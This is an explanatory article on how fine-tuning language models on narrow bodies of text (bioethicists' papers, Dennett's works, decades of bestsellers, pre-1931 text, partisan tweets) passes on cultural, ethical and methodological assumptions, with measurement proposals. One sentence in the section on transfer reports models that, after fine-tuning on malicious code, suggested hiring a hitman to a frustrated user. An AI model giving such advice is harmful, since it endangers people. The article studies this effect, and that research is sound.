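# How training on a narrow body of writing transfers its assumptions into language model outputs

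## What does it mean for a model to take on the assumptions of its training text?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Developers often train an existing model further on a smaller body of writing, such as one author's papers, the journals of one field, or the posts of one online community. This further training, called fine-tuning, teaches the model facts and a writing style. It can also teach the model the text's unstated assumptions, which the model may then apply to questions the text doesn't address.

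An invented sentence, of a kind common in bioethics papers, shows what such assumptions look like:

> Because the patient was competent, her physicians wronged her by telling her sons the prognosis first, and our interviews with fourteen clinicians show how common this still is.

The sentence makes a moral claim about one case and an empirical claim about medicine, and both rest on unstated premises. The cultural premise is that news of a grave diagnosis belongs to the individual rather than the household. In many families the sons would expect to hear first, but the sentence presents this as unusual. The ethical premise is that a patient's control over information about herself outweighs any distress the physicians hoped to spare her. The methodological premise is that fourteen interviews can establish how common a practice is, which an epidemiologist would dispute.

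"Cultural" is the loosest of these labels. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) treats culture as patterns of meaning and practice that people learn, share and contest. It adds that the conventions of a community of readers can "naturalize assumptions", so that members stop noticing them as assumptions. The labels also overlap. For example, who should first hear a diagnosis is a matter of both custom and ethics.

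### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes an enormous quantity of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model with further training as an assistant, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

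The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of its Olmo 3 models' development. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material strong in mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 to 100 billion more to help the model handle long documents. The training that makes the model an assistant comes after these stages. A prolific scholar's collected papers might run to one or two million tokens, less than a millionth of the pretraining text.

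The simplest way to train on such a collection is to continue pretraining on the raw documents. Supervised fine-tuning instead uses questions and answers made from the collection. The model learns to predict each answer from its question, and usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preferred and rejected answers directly, without the second model. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match a given text token by token, while preference training works on whole responses and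 also shows the model what to avoid. The model therefore picks up an author's assumptions by imitation in the first two methods, and through somebody's choice of the better answer in preference training.

Many experimenters save memory with low-rank adapters, the method of *LoRA* (2021). These leave the original weight matrices fixed and train only a small correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a rank of 8 and a width of 4,096 as typical. At those sizes, the correction to a square matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the matrix itself.

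### What the training loss rewards

Pretraining, further training on documents and supervised fine-tuning all reduce the same quantity, the average next-token loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Here T is the number of tokens, the sum runs over every position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual token at that position, given all the tokens before it. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 1, and it adds more the lower that probability was.

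Suppose the text so far is "The physicians told her sons first, which was", and the only possible continuations are "wrong" and "usual". The starting model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.2 and "usual" 0.8, but in the bioethics papers "wrong" follows nine times out of ten. The average loss is −(0.9 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.8), or about 1.47. If training raises the probability of "wrong" to 0.9, the loss falls to its minimum, about 0.33. The average update to the model's score for "wrong" is proportional to 0.9 − p, where p is the model's probability for "wrong", so it reaches zero when p matches the frequency in the papers.

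If the text is instead "The hospital was in" and the continuations are "Boston" and "Chicago", with the same frequencies and starting probabilities as before, every figure stays the same, because the formula has no term for whether a token states a fact or a judgment. What the model learns depends on how consistently one token follows the text. If the papers' authors had disagreed, writing "wrong" half the time and "usual" the other half, the model would learn to give the two words equal probability. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the example "Killing innocent people is ___", where the probabilities for the next word depend on the values that guided the people who wrote the training texts.

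Models may favor truth over errors that vary, but a consistent error can remove that advantage. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this on small networks trained from scratch. Each mathematical problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a network of 86 million parameters gave it 59%, and smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one false rule, networks of every size gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. A false rule constructed differently did somewhat worse, so a consistent error does not always do as well as the truth. The shared premises of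 a school of thought seem much more like a consistent rule than like random noise. But it is hard to say how far the result applies to them, because the models were small and were trained on mathematics, where answers can be checked in a way that moral premises cannot.

A finished model also does not always reproduce the frequencies it learned. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that models' answers shift from what is statistically likely towards what is ideal under some system of values. The loss therefore explains how a judgement can get into the weights, but not how it will affect a given answer.

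### Resnik's argument

Philip Resnik, a linguist at the University of Maryland, builds a much larger claim on this loss in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025). He judges a language model by how closely its probabilities match those of human writing. A close match, he argues, is hardly possible unless the model captures much of the hidden structure in people's heads that produced the writing. That structure includes grammar and everyday physics, but also racial stereotypes and extreme nationalism, and the statistics of words don't distinguish the harmful parts from the rest.

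His example is three statements about nurses, all statistically true in the United States today. The first, that a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, is part of the meaning of the word. The second, that a nurse is likely to wear blue at work, could have been otherwise, but anyone may use it. The third, that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, could also have been otherwise, but it would be inappropriate for a party guest to guess from it that the woman in a dress was a nurse and the man in a suit was not. "Nurse" appears near "hospital" because of what nurses are and near "she" because of how a society has distributed its jobs, but in the training text both are just words that occur near "nurse".

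Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to pick up these distinctions. He asks critics for a counter-argument, or for evidence that goes deeper than a model's direct answers, since a model can answer impeccably while the prejudice persists in its internal representations. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) has since provided some evidence of that kind from 14 open models. It found that the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) behind moral verdicts play the same role in verdicts on manners, prudence, taste and evidence, which is consistent with Resnik's view. But Liga, Yu and Magnini could also read the kind of standard at stake from the models' internal states, and when asked which kind of standard applied to a case, the models gave the highest probability to the right one on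 81 to 92% of prompts. So the models represent the distinction between kinds of norm, even if their moral verdicts make little use of it. In seven of eight models, removing the relevant information weakened those verdicts by only 2 to 11%.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found more confusion. It used 68 sentences in which grammar and morality varied independently. People's ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05), but ratings by Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, correlated at 0.46. For example, the model gave a reduced grammar rating to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. Several other open models showed a similar pattern, but the closed models did not. Given the two studies, "no basis for distinguishing" is too strong a description of today's models, though some of them do mix the two in the way that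 worries Resnik. Neither study tested Resnik's distinction between definitions, usable facts and unacceptable inferences.

Resnik's argument shows less about later training than its title suggests. It concerns a general-purpose model trained on a vast, unselected sample of human text, and he grants that selected materials, which a narrow corpus is by definition, might lead to less bias. The training loss does not keep assumptions out, but the argument doesn't settle whether a few hundred papers can change a model already trained on trillions of tokens, or on which questions. Preference training complicates the matter because, unlike the loss, it marks some outputs as better than others. Resnik answers that these judgments come from a small group of people with biases of their own, and that standard RLHF penalises the model for moving far from its original state, so most of the old structure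 survives. This is a reason to doubt that preference training removes bias completely, but it gives no estimate of how much a particular round of training changes.

### What counts as transfer

An assistant fine-tuned on ten years of a bioethics journal may change in several ways. It may pick up the journal's style, such as "we argue that" and numbered cases. It may gain topic knowledge and correctly list the criteria for a patient's competence. It may change its stance, answering no when asked whether a doctor should tell the family first, where it used to say that it depends. Or it may acquire a general disposition to favor the individual, which also affects its answers about arranged marriage, school uniforms and joint bank accounts. Resnik cites an extreme case from Betley and colleagues, whose models, after fine-tuning on malicious computer code, suggested hiring a hitman to a user who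 was fed up with their husband.

It is easy to mistake a model's writing style for its stance. If we only count words, a model that has just learned to write "autonomy" often will look like one whose answers put autonomy first. A better test is to make the model choose between two plainly worded actions, because knowing the journal's vocabulary doesn't help it choose.

Even a real change of stance may have little to do with the assumption under study. Fine-tuning on almost anything disturbs a model somewhat, and academic prose of any kind may make its answers firmer. The measurement therefore needs two points of comparison: the starting model, as it was just before the fine-tuning, and a matched control, which is the same starting model after the same training on comparable text that lacks the assumption. If S is the share of test questions on which a model gives the answer that the assumption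 favours, then

transfer = (S_corpus − S_start) − (S_control − S_start)

Suppose the starting model favours telling the patient first in 60% of dilemmas, the model trained on bioethics does so in 85%, and a control trained on an equal quantity of kidney research does so in 70%. Of the bioethics model's 25-point increase, 10 points come from training on medical prose in general, since the control rose by that much, and the remaining 15 are transfer.

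Although the starting model cancels out of the formula, its score is still needed to tell which trained model changed. If the bioethics model had stayed at 60% and the control had dropped to 45%, the formula would again give 15 points, but the kidney papers would have caused the change.

It is hard to find comparison text that differs only in the assumption. Krestnikov could create it by keeping the problems, their format and their frequency the same and changing only the structure of the errors. Real writing, such as the bioethicists' own papers used to train the AUTOGEN models, has no exact match, so researchers must use an approximate one. They must also allow for chance differences between training runs.

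### Bias or positionality

Most of the literature calls these effects bias. Resnik starts from a value-free definition, in which an entity is biased to the extent that its output follows its prior inclinations and ignores the case in front of it. For him, harmful bias depends on information that it is unacceptable to use, so somebody has to decide what is unacceptable. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *From Bias to Positionality*, arguing that bias is always deviation from a standard, which the word itself leaves unstated. The law can supply that standard for a hiring decision, but there is none when a model drafts an essay on family duty. They also cite a survey of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models, 82% of which gave no working definition of the term.

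Some writers prefer the term "positionality", which comes from feminist philosophy of science. Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding argued that all knowledge comes from a particular position and that objectivity requires stating it. On this view, a model has no neutral setting that developers could restore. The corpus, the tuning, the deployer's instructions and the conversation itself each add to its position in turn. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea empirically by comparing datasets and models with the judgements of different groups of people on social acceptability and hate speech. The datasets and models agreed most closely with Western, White, college-educated and younger people.

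Murray-Rust and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that marginalised people developed the concept for themselves, and it is now used to describe corporate technology. The second is that a model cannot answer for a position as a person can. They reply that the concept is a diagnostic tool and does not make the model a speaker. Resnik partly sympathises with the view that no neutral standpoint exists, but he resists the conclusion that models are therefore no worse than people, because a model's bias is part of its design, which can be changed.

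The definition of transfer above does not depend on which position is right. The 15 points in the example are a difference between models that each already have a position, so measuring them requires no neutral model as a baseline. Calling that difference a harm or an improvement does require deciding which answer the patient should have received.

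## What do models trained on one author or one period reproduce?

*AUTOGEN* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) describes four versions of GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, that a group of bioethicists fine-tuned on their own published papers. One was trained on Sebastian Porsdam Mann's papers, one on Brian Earp's, one on Julian Savulescu's, and one on all three men's work together. The group wanted to know whether such a model could help a scholar draft prose and come up with ideas. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu (2023) explain that they used only papers on which they were first authors, and which they had therefore largely written themselves. This restriction was sensible because a paper with five authors may rest on the premises of any of them.

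The group gave each model the title and abstract of a real or hypothetical paper and had it draft the introduction. They informally judged the drafts against GPT-3's. Many of the AUTOGEN drafts were better in format, style, overall quality and the novelty of their ideas, but their quality varied more than GPT-3's, and longer drafts tended to trail off. The group later repeated the fine-tuning on GPT-3.5. The new models wrote somewhat more coherently and handled requests in other formats better, but otherwise performed much the same.

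The evaluation did not measure values. Savulescu, for instance, has long defended using medicine to enhance healthy people, but the group didn't check whether the model trained on his papers defended this more often than GPT-3 or the model trained on Earp's papers did. The design would have suited such a check, because the three models had the same starting point and were trained in the same way on papers from one field, which makes them close to matched controls for one another.

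The closest evidence is Porsdam Mann and Savulescu's impression that the fine-tuned model "appeared to adapt to our style of argumentation". In the commentary *Publish with AUTOGEN or Perish*, Erler (2023) was sceptical that personalized models can copy much of a person's reasoning, which seems far harder than copying their prose. He was probably right about GPT-3, but a model can learn a premise without being able to reason like the person who holds it. In the earlier example about telling a patient's sons first, the model only had to learn which of two words usually came next.

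Some later writing claims more than the AUTOGEN experiment showed. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* proposes that doctors train models on their own research so that the output reflects their values more accurately, and adds that such models have outperformed models without that training. AUTOGEN's drafts often outperformed GPT-3's, but nobody scored them on how well they reflected an author's values.

The group published one AUTOGEN sentence that amounts to a stance. It closes their reply to the commentaries, *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* (2024), and is a recommendation, which the group endorsed, that academics engage with the technology "rather than trying to stop or restrict further development". Fine-tuning on the group's writing may have passed on their optimism, but the starting model might have written the same thing without it, and the prompt may have steered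 it in that direction.

### The dispute over blind spots

Two of the commentaries raised the question of bias, which the experiment had left out. In *The Impact of AUTOGEN and Similar Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2023), the bioethicist David B. Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini expected the models to repeat the biases and weaknesses of the papers they were trained on. They thought these flaws would be especially hard to find because they lie in ethical frameworks, values, and cultural and ideological assumptions, which are difficult even to define. Similarly, in a passage that the reply quotes, Laacke and Gauckler argued that a person's writing carries their "prejudice, blind spots, and fallacies" along with their style and strengths.

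Porsdam Mann and colleagues accepted that this was likely correct, but answered that writing by hand has the same problem and that language models can help find such biases in both handwritten and generated text. In discussing who deserves credit for such writing, they also observed that personalization is a matter of degree. The output follows the author's prose and arguments more closely when the fine-tuning papers dominate, but reflects more of the model's general training, including its biases, when the author has published little. They thought the degree of personalization was significant in their own models and called for more experiments.

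The comparison with handwriting works only when the user wrote the papers the model was trained on. Another commentator, Hazem Zohny, proposed that junior scholars fine-tune models on senior colleagues' papers, so that the benefits would not all go to people with long publication lists. A doctoral student who drafts with a model trained on her supervisor's papers may acquire his blind spots in addition to her own. Students have always absorbed their supervisors' premises, but usually by following the arguments and asking about them, and a draft introduction gives her no occasion to do either.

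Zohny's proposal would also spread one person's blind spots to more people. Forty students writing without a model will have somewhat different blind spots and may catch one another's, but if they all use a model of the same eminent scholar, they are more likely to miss the same things. Erler similarly worried that general-purpose models might suggest the same few ideas to large numbers of researchers. Zohny thought some homogenization might be welcome because academic writing is often opaque. That view is reasonable for prose style but much harder to defend for moral premises.

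Porsdam Mann and colleagues were sympathetic to Zohny's idea. They thought it relatively unproblematic for scholars whose impairments have kept them from publishing much to train a model on a senior colleague's papers, with permission. But getting permission does not change the assumptions a user takes from the papers. The group's own fourth model is a mild example, since Earp would be drawing partly on the assumptions of the other two when he drafted with it.

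The senior scholars Zohny has in mind are the ones with enough papers to dominate a model's output, so the models most useful to a student are probably also the most likely to pass on those scholars' premises.

The group's general remedy, which they call co-creation, is for a person to check and edit every draft and take responsibility for it. However, a scholar who checks a model trained on her own papers will tend to miss the premises she still shares with them. Zohny's student might do better, since outsiders sometimes notice what insiders take for granted, but a student who chose the model because she admired the author is unlikely to be a good critic. A second language model could check the drafts, but it would help only if it didn't make the same assumption. Someone would also have to tell it what kind of assumption to look for, which is the difficulty David Resnik and Hosseini started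 from.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collected four of the model's answers to each without picking the best, and asked people to find Dennett's answer among the five. Experts on Dennett's work chose correctly about 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers had expected the experts to do much better.

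The test measured whether an answer could pass for Dennett's. Passing required more than matching his style, because an expert would presumably reject a fluent paragraph arguing that the mind is an immaterial substance. The model must therefore have often produced views that Dennett could have held. But the questions were about subjects he had written about for decades, such as free will and whether a robot could have beliefs, so the model could draw on positions he had stated outright in his books. The test did not cover his unstated assumptions or subjects he never discussed.

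The study also didn't compare the fine-tuned model, which produced all four machine answers, with the original GPT-3. GPT-3's pretraining data almost certainly included text by and about Dennett, so the results don't show how much of the resemblance came from fine-tuning.

### Seven decades of bestsellers

Researchers can't question people as they were in the 1950s, so studies of periods have to compare models with one another. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) assembled BookPAGE, a collection of 593 popular novels from 1950 to 2019, with between 64 and 97 books for each decade. The novels came mostly from the bestseller lists of the trade magazine Publishers Weekly. The researchers cut the books into segments of about 8,000 tokens and turned them into sentence-completion exercises. They then fine-tuned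 three models (Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro) on one decade at a time, producing seven versions of each.

The test prompts were also unfinished sentences, because direct questions about prejudice could prompt guarded answers. One was "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". Others left the model to describe the person who cleans the house while the speaker is at work, the top student in a physics class, or a murderer the speaker has just caught. Similar prompts covered race, religion and sexual orientation. Every version completed each prompt 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the completions by the group they mentioned. In a preliminary check, its sorting matched human judgement in 46 of 50 cases.

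Women appeared in leadership roles in 8% of the completions from the 1950s version and 22% of those from the 2010s version. In between, the share fell to 4% before jumping to 12% in the 1990s. Madhusudan and colleagues also report that references to same-sex relationships went from none in the 1980s to 10% in the 2000s, and that negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26% to 38% in the 2000s. They suggest third-wave feminism, the growing visibility of gay people and the September 11 attacks as explanations, but present the method as a way to generate hypotheses for historians and social scientists to investigate.

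Some of these figures may be based on very few completions. If each one comes from one prompt given 50 times to one model, as the set-up suggests, 8% is four completions and 22% is eleven. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test for small counts. A consistent pattern across seven decades and three models would be better evidence than the two endpoints.

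Each decade acts as an approximate control for the others. The 1950s and 2010s versions share a starting model, a training procedure and a type of text, so the original training alone can't explain why they differ by 14 points. But bestsellers from different decades differ in more than their attitudes. For example, men outnumbered women among the authors by a margin that narrowed in recent decades, so some of the change may reflect who was writing.

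It is less clear what kind of assumption the models reproduced. A 1950s novel in which the company president is a man may simply describe companies as they were. A model that continues in the same way has learned what readers of those novels would have expected. That is a cultural assumption about what is normal, but not necessarily an ethical one about whether women are fit to run a company. The prompts also resemble lines from a novel, which the models were trained to continue, so the completions don't show whether the 1950s version would give a real company different advice about its next chief executive.

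The researchers' check that the fine-tuning had worked also measured content rather than outlook. They calculated what share of the names in a model's answers, such as names of people and places, also occurred in the 1950s books. For Llama, this share rose from 0.4% before fine-tuning to 23% after. The model had clearly learned from the books, but it could have picked up their names without their values.

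### Models with no modern text

A version of Llama fine-tuned on 1950s novels retains what it learned from later text. Its pretraining may even have included many of the same novels, since 59% of the 1950s titles, and 92% of those from the 1990s and 2000s, also appear in Books3, a collection that developers have used to train language models. When the model completes a sentence in the style of the 1950s, it may be drawing on the novels or on later writing about that decade. Training a new model entirely on old text removes most of this ambiguity, because its training data contains almost nothing written later.

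Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model of this kind. They call it a "vintage" language model, a term they credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans. Its training text consists of 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, according to the project's page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* lists the sources as books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law, and says the team chose the cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

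When prompted about the world of 2026, talkie described a Europe of a billion people, crossed by iron railroads, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days. Its answer called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but also warned of lingering animosities and possible conflicts between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. A modern assistant prompted to play a person of 1930 could produce something similar, but its training text includes the Second World War, which may affect what its answer mentions.

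The team's quantitative test of talkie's knowledge used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times and measured how improbable each one was under the model. Improbability rose sharply for events after 1930, peaked for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This confirms that talkie contains little information about later events, but the model can assign a low probability to a description of the United Nations without tending to express any particular view of it.

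Researchers can estimate how much of talkie's outlook comes from the period by comparing it with a modern twin, which the team released for this purpose. The twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of training computation. Suppose that, in a set of marital disputes, talkie advises the wife to defer to her husband 70% of the time and the twin does so 20% of the time. Both began as untrained networks with no learned tendencies, so the 50-point difference must come mainly from their training data. Comparing Llama with a version fine-tuned on novels would show only how far the novels had shifted a model that already reflected modern views.

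The twin is still an imperfect control, because old text differs from modern text in both quality and outlook. The Decoder reports that in the team's experiments, models trained on standard machine transcriptions of old pages reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A model trained on garbled text may answer more erratically, and a model that picks almost at random between two options will score near 50% whatever people believed in 1930. If the twin scores 20%, some of the gap may therefore come from talkie's lack of skill rather than from old-fashioned attitudes. Researchers would need to check that talkie understands the dilemmas before interpreting the gap.

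*History LLMs* (Göttlich et al., 2025), a project led from the University of Zurich, describes Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on dated historical text with cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The 1929 and 1933 models should differ mainly in the text from the intervening years, while the kinds of source and the quality of the transcription stay roughly the same. If their answers about democracy differed, for example, the years covered would be a much more plausible cause than they would be in a comparison between a model trained on old books and one trained on the modern web.

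Even a perfect vintage model would reproduce the outlook of the people who published, rather than of everyone alive at the time. Writing published in English before 1931 excludes most of the world and much of the population of Britain and America. BookPAGE has the same limitation on a smaller scale, because a bestseller list records what people bought, and the listed authors were predominantly white and Christian.

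### How modern values get back in

Later material can enter a vintage corpus by accident. A 1960 edition of a 1925 book may include a new preface, or a library catalogue may give the wrong date. Talkie's developers built a classifier to remove such text, but some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations still got through. These leaks are easy to recognise because the events have known dates. It would be harder to notice the influence of a 1960 preface that apologised for the original author's views on race.

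Turning the base model into a chat model creates a greater risk. The team first fine-tuned talkie on instructions and responses taken from old reference works, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. These sources fit the period, but they are also a narrow corpus. Etiquette manuals and fables are written largely to teach people how to behave, so the chat model may be primmer and quicker to moralise than pretraining on newspapers and court reports would have made it.

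In the next stage, preference training, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, judged talkie's answers. This was meant only to improve how well talkie followed instructions, but Claude read the whole answer, including any opinions in it. Suppose talkie writes two equally clear replies to a question about whether married women should have jobs, and Claude tends to prefer the one that a reader today would find less offensive. Over many such comparisons, talkie would move towards present-day opinion without training on any modern text. The developers accept that this stage inevitably introduces some anachronistic behaviour.

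Madhusudan and colleagues also used a modern model, GPT-4, but only to sort completions that the BookPAGE models had already produced, so its mistakes could distort the counts but not change the models. The Zurich group tried to make its models conversational while interfering as little as possible with the judgements they had acquired from pretraining.

The base version of talkie is therefore better for studying the values of the period, even though it only continues text and is hard to question. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Introducing talkie*, notes that both versions are available under an open licence, so anyone can give them the same unfinished sentences and compare the results. A difference between the two would show the combined effect of the old manuals and the modern judge. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need a copy of the model saved after the fine-tuning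 on the manuals and before Claude began judging its answers.

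## What do models trained on one field or one community reproduce?

Members of a research field tend to share a sense of what makes a study good. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tried to measure that sense in machine learning in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took the 100 most cited papers from two prestigious conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Highly cited papers reflect what the field rewards, and may differ from its average paper.

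The researchers defined a value as a property that people consider desirable in a thing of a given kind, such as speed in an antelope. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper sentence by sentence and recorded every property that a sentence held up as good. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, added others as they found them, and ended with 59 values. Pairs of readers annotated 40% of the papers. The pairs agreed only moderately on which values a given paper contained (a chance-corrected score of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement) but substantially on which values were most common overall.

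Performance appeared in 96% of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, generalization in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, and the team is unlikely to have missed values it had been looking for from the start. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no social need or effect, and 98% mentioned no possible harm. Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines its leading values in ways that favour already powerful organisations. That claim depends on how one reads the quoted passages, and the counts alone can't establish it.

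Writers who report that a method is three points more accurate than its rivals assume that accuracy is what matters, but they rarely argue for it. A model trained on thousands of such papers would learn to follow "we evaluate our method by" with a measurement, usually of accuracy or speed.

The missing values would probably have a different effect, changing what the model brings up more than how it answers direct questions. Papers that never discuss autonomy give a model little reason to change its view of autonomy, so if someone asked whether autonomy matters, the model might answer as it did before training on them. But if asked to plan an evaluation of a hospital's triage software, it might propose tests of accuracy and running time and never ask whether patients can refuse to be sorted by it.

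### Do a field's methods carry over?

No published experiment appears to have tested that prediction by training a model on the literature of economics, medicine, law or psychology and then checking whether it had adopted the discipline's standards of evidence. Developers have trained models on academic writing for years, but for other purposes. For example, *SsciBERT* (2022) describes a model trained on social science texts to help with text mining, where what matters is how well the model processes papers.

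The nearest result from economics comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to take a chosen attitude to risk. They defined the value of an option as

V = μ − βR

where μ is the expected payoff, R is the risk, and β sets how much the chooser dislikes risk. Training adjusted the gap between the model's scores for the available options until it matched the gap that the formula required. The researchers then estimated β from the model's choices on menus it had not seen. For a target of 0.0001 they obtained 0.000087, and for a target of 0.0045 they obtained 0.00456. A fairly small model can therefore learn a rule of evaluation closely and apply it to new choices. But the training aimed at the rule directly. An economics journal contains arguments and findings, and a reader has to infer its attitude to risk, if it has one.

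In a 2026 talk, *Examining the worldviews embedded in LLMs*, the University of Helsinki social scientist Matti Nelimarkka discusses fine-tuning models on specific worldviews, partly to expose biases and partly to see whether social scientists could use a model with a chosen theoretical stance. His profile at the Centre for Social Data Science lists "rebiased language models" among his research interests. The summary of the talk contains no measurements, so it isn't evidence that a theoretical stance transfers. In a 2026 article, members of his group, Helsinki Social Computing, point out that social scientists broadly agree that technology embodies values but have seldom examined the values in language-processing tools. The scarcity of work like Nelimarkka's may reflect this wider neglect.

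In *Fine-Tuning as Repair?*, Dal Molin and Rowe trained a model from a declared theoretical position, drawing on care ethics and Haraway's account of situated knowledge. They built a dataset with 65 participants, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on it, and had 19 other people question the model to check for gender bias. They present this as a proof of concept for a way of repairing models. Because the participants produced the training material for that purpose, the project can't show what a model would absorb from existing feminist theory journals. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) also uses datasets that researchers generated for the experiment.

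A proper test would use one subject that two disciplines study differently. Health economists and medical anthropologists both write about why patients return to hospital soon after discharge, but the economists mostly analyse administrative records, while the anthropologists mostly interview and observe people. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each literature, using equal amounts of text from the same years and the same training settings. A third copy, trained on hospital news that contains no research methods, would be the matched control. Each version would need several training runs.

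The test questions should then be about something other than hospitals. For example, the researchers could ask each model whether a town should evaluate its new night bus by comparing its accident figures with those of a similar town or by spending three weeks talking to passengers. Either answer is defensible, so a model would have no reason to prefer the first just because it knew more about statistics. A model may still favour the kind of study it understands best. The researchers could check this by planting errors in studies of both kinds and seeing which errors each model finds.

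To detect the questions that a discipline doesn't ask, the researchers need a more open format. They could have each model propose twenty things worth finding out about the night bus, then count how many concern cost and how many concern other matters, such as whether passengers feel safe. Schemes for classifying the values expressed in research papers could help them choose the literatures. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach of Birhane and colleagues to ten values, including openness, usability and theoretical understanding. *Research Borderlands* (2025) uses a similar list to compare how research cultures frame their papers.

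Even if a study clearly showed that a model had picked up a field's assumptions, readers would still have to judge whether they improved its answers. If a model trained on clinical trials started requesting a control group whenever somebody claimed that a treatment worked, most people would call that an improvement. The same habit would be a fault if the model rejected a historian's account of a strike because there was no comparable city without a strike.

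### Partisan tweets and a national survey

Political communities are easier to study than disciplines because surveys record what their members think. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, lists imitating people with different stances among the opportunities for social science. In an early attempt, *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one model on tweets by Republicans and another on tweets by Democrats, then compared the attitudes in the models' outputs with those of voters.

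The researchers inferred each user's party from the politicians the user followed. They classified users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republicans, and as Republicans if they followed two Republican politicians and no Democrats. Each side contributed about 4.76 million tweets, posted between January 2019 and 10 April 2020. The researchers stopped there because the American National Election Studies began surveying 3,080 adults that day, and they didn't want later events to leak into the training data.

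The survey asked people to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100. The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Joe Biden is the", and had it write 1,000 completions. A second program classified each completion as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers averaged these ratings to get the community's score. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters, correctly identified which party rated the person or group more highly for 97.3% of the 30 items, averaged over five repetitions. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's most likely next word was "liar" and the Democratic model's was "hero".

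But the task was easy. Democrats gave the higher rating to 70% of the items, so always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%. A search of the tweets for each surname, averaging the sentiment of the matches, scored 93.3%, about one fewer correct answer than the fine-tuned models. GPT-3, which was not trained on these tweets, also scored 93.3% with its best prompt when the researchers asked it to speak as a Democrat or a Republican.

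Much of the output was also copied. Jiang and colleagues found that, with the best-scoring form of prompt, 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared word for word in the training tweets, ignoring capitalization. They suggest making fewer passes through the data to reduce this copying. Repeating what Democrats wrote about Donald Trump is a weaker result than inferring an opinion that nobody expressed. Still, a version of GPT-2 that they trained from scratch on only the tweets scored 90.7%, and its attitudes can only have come from the community's writing.

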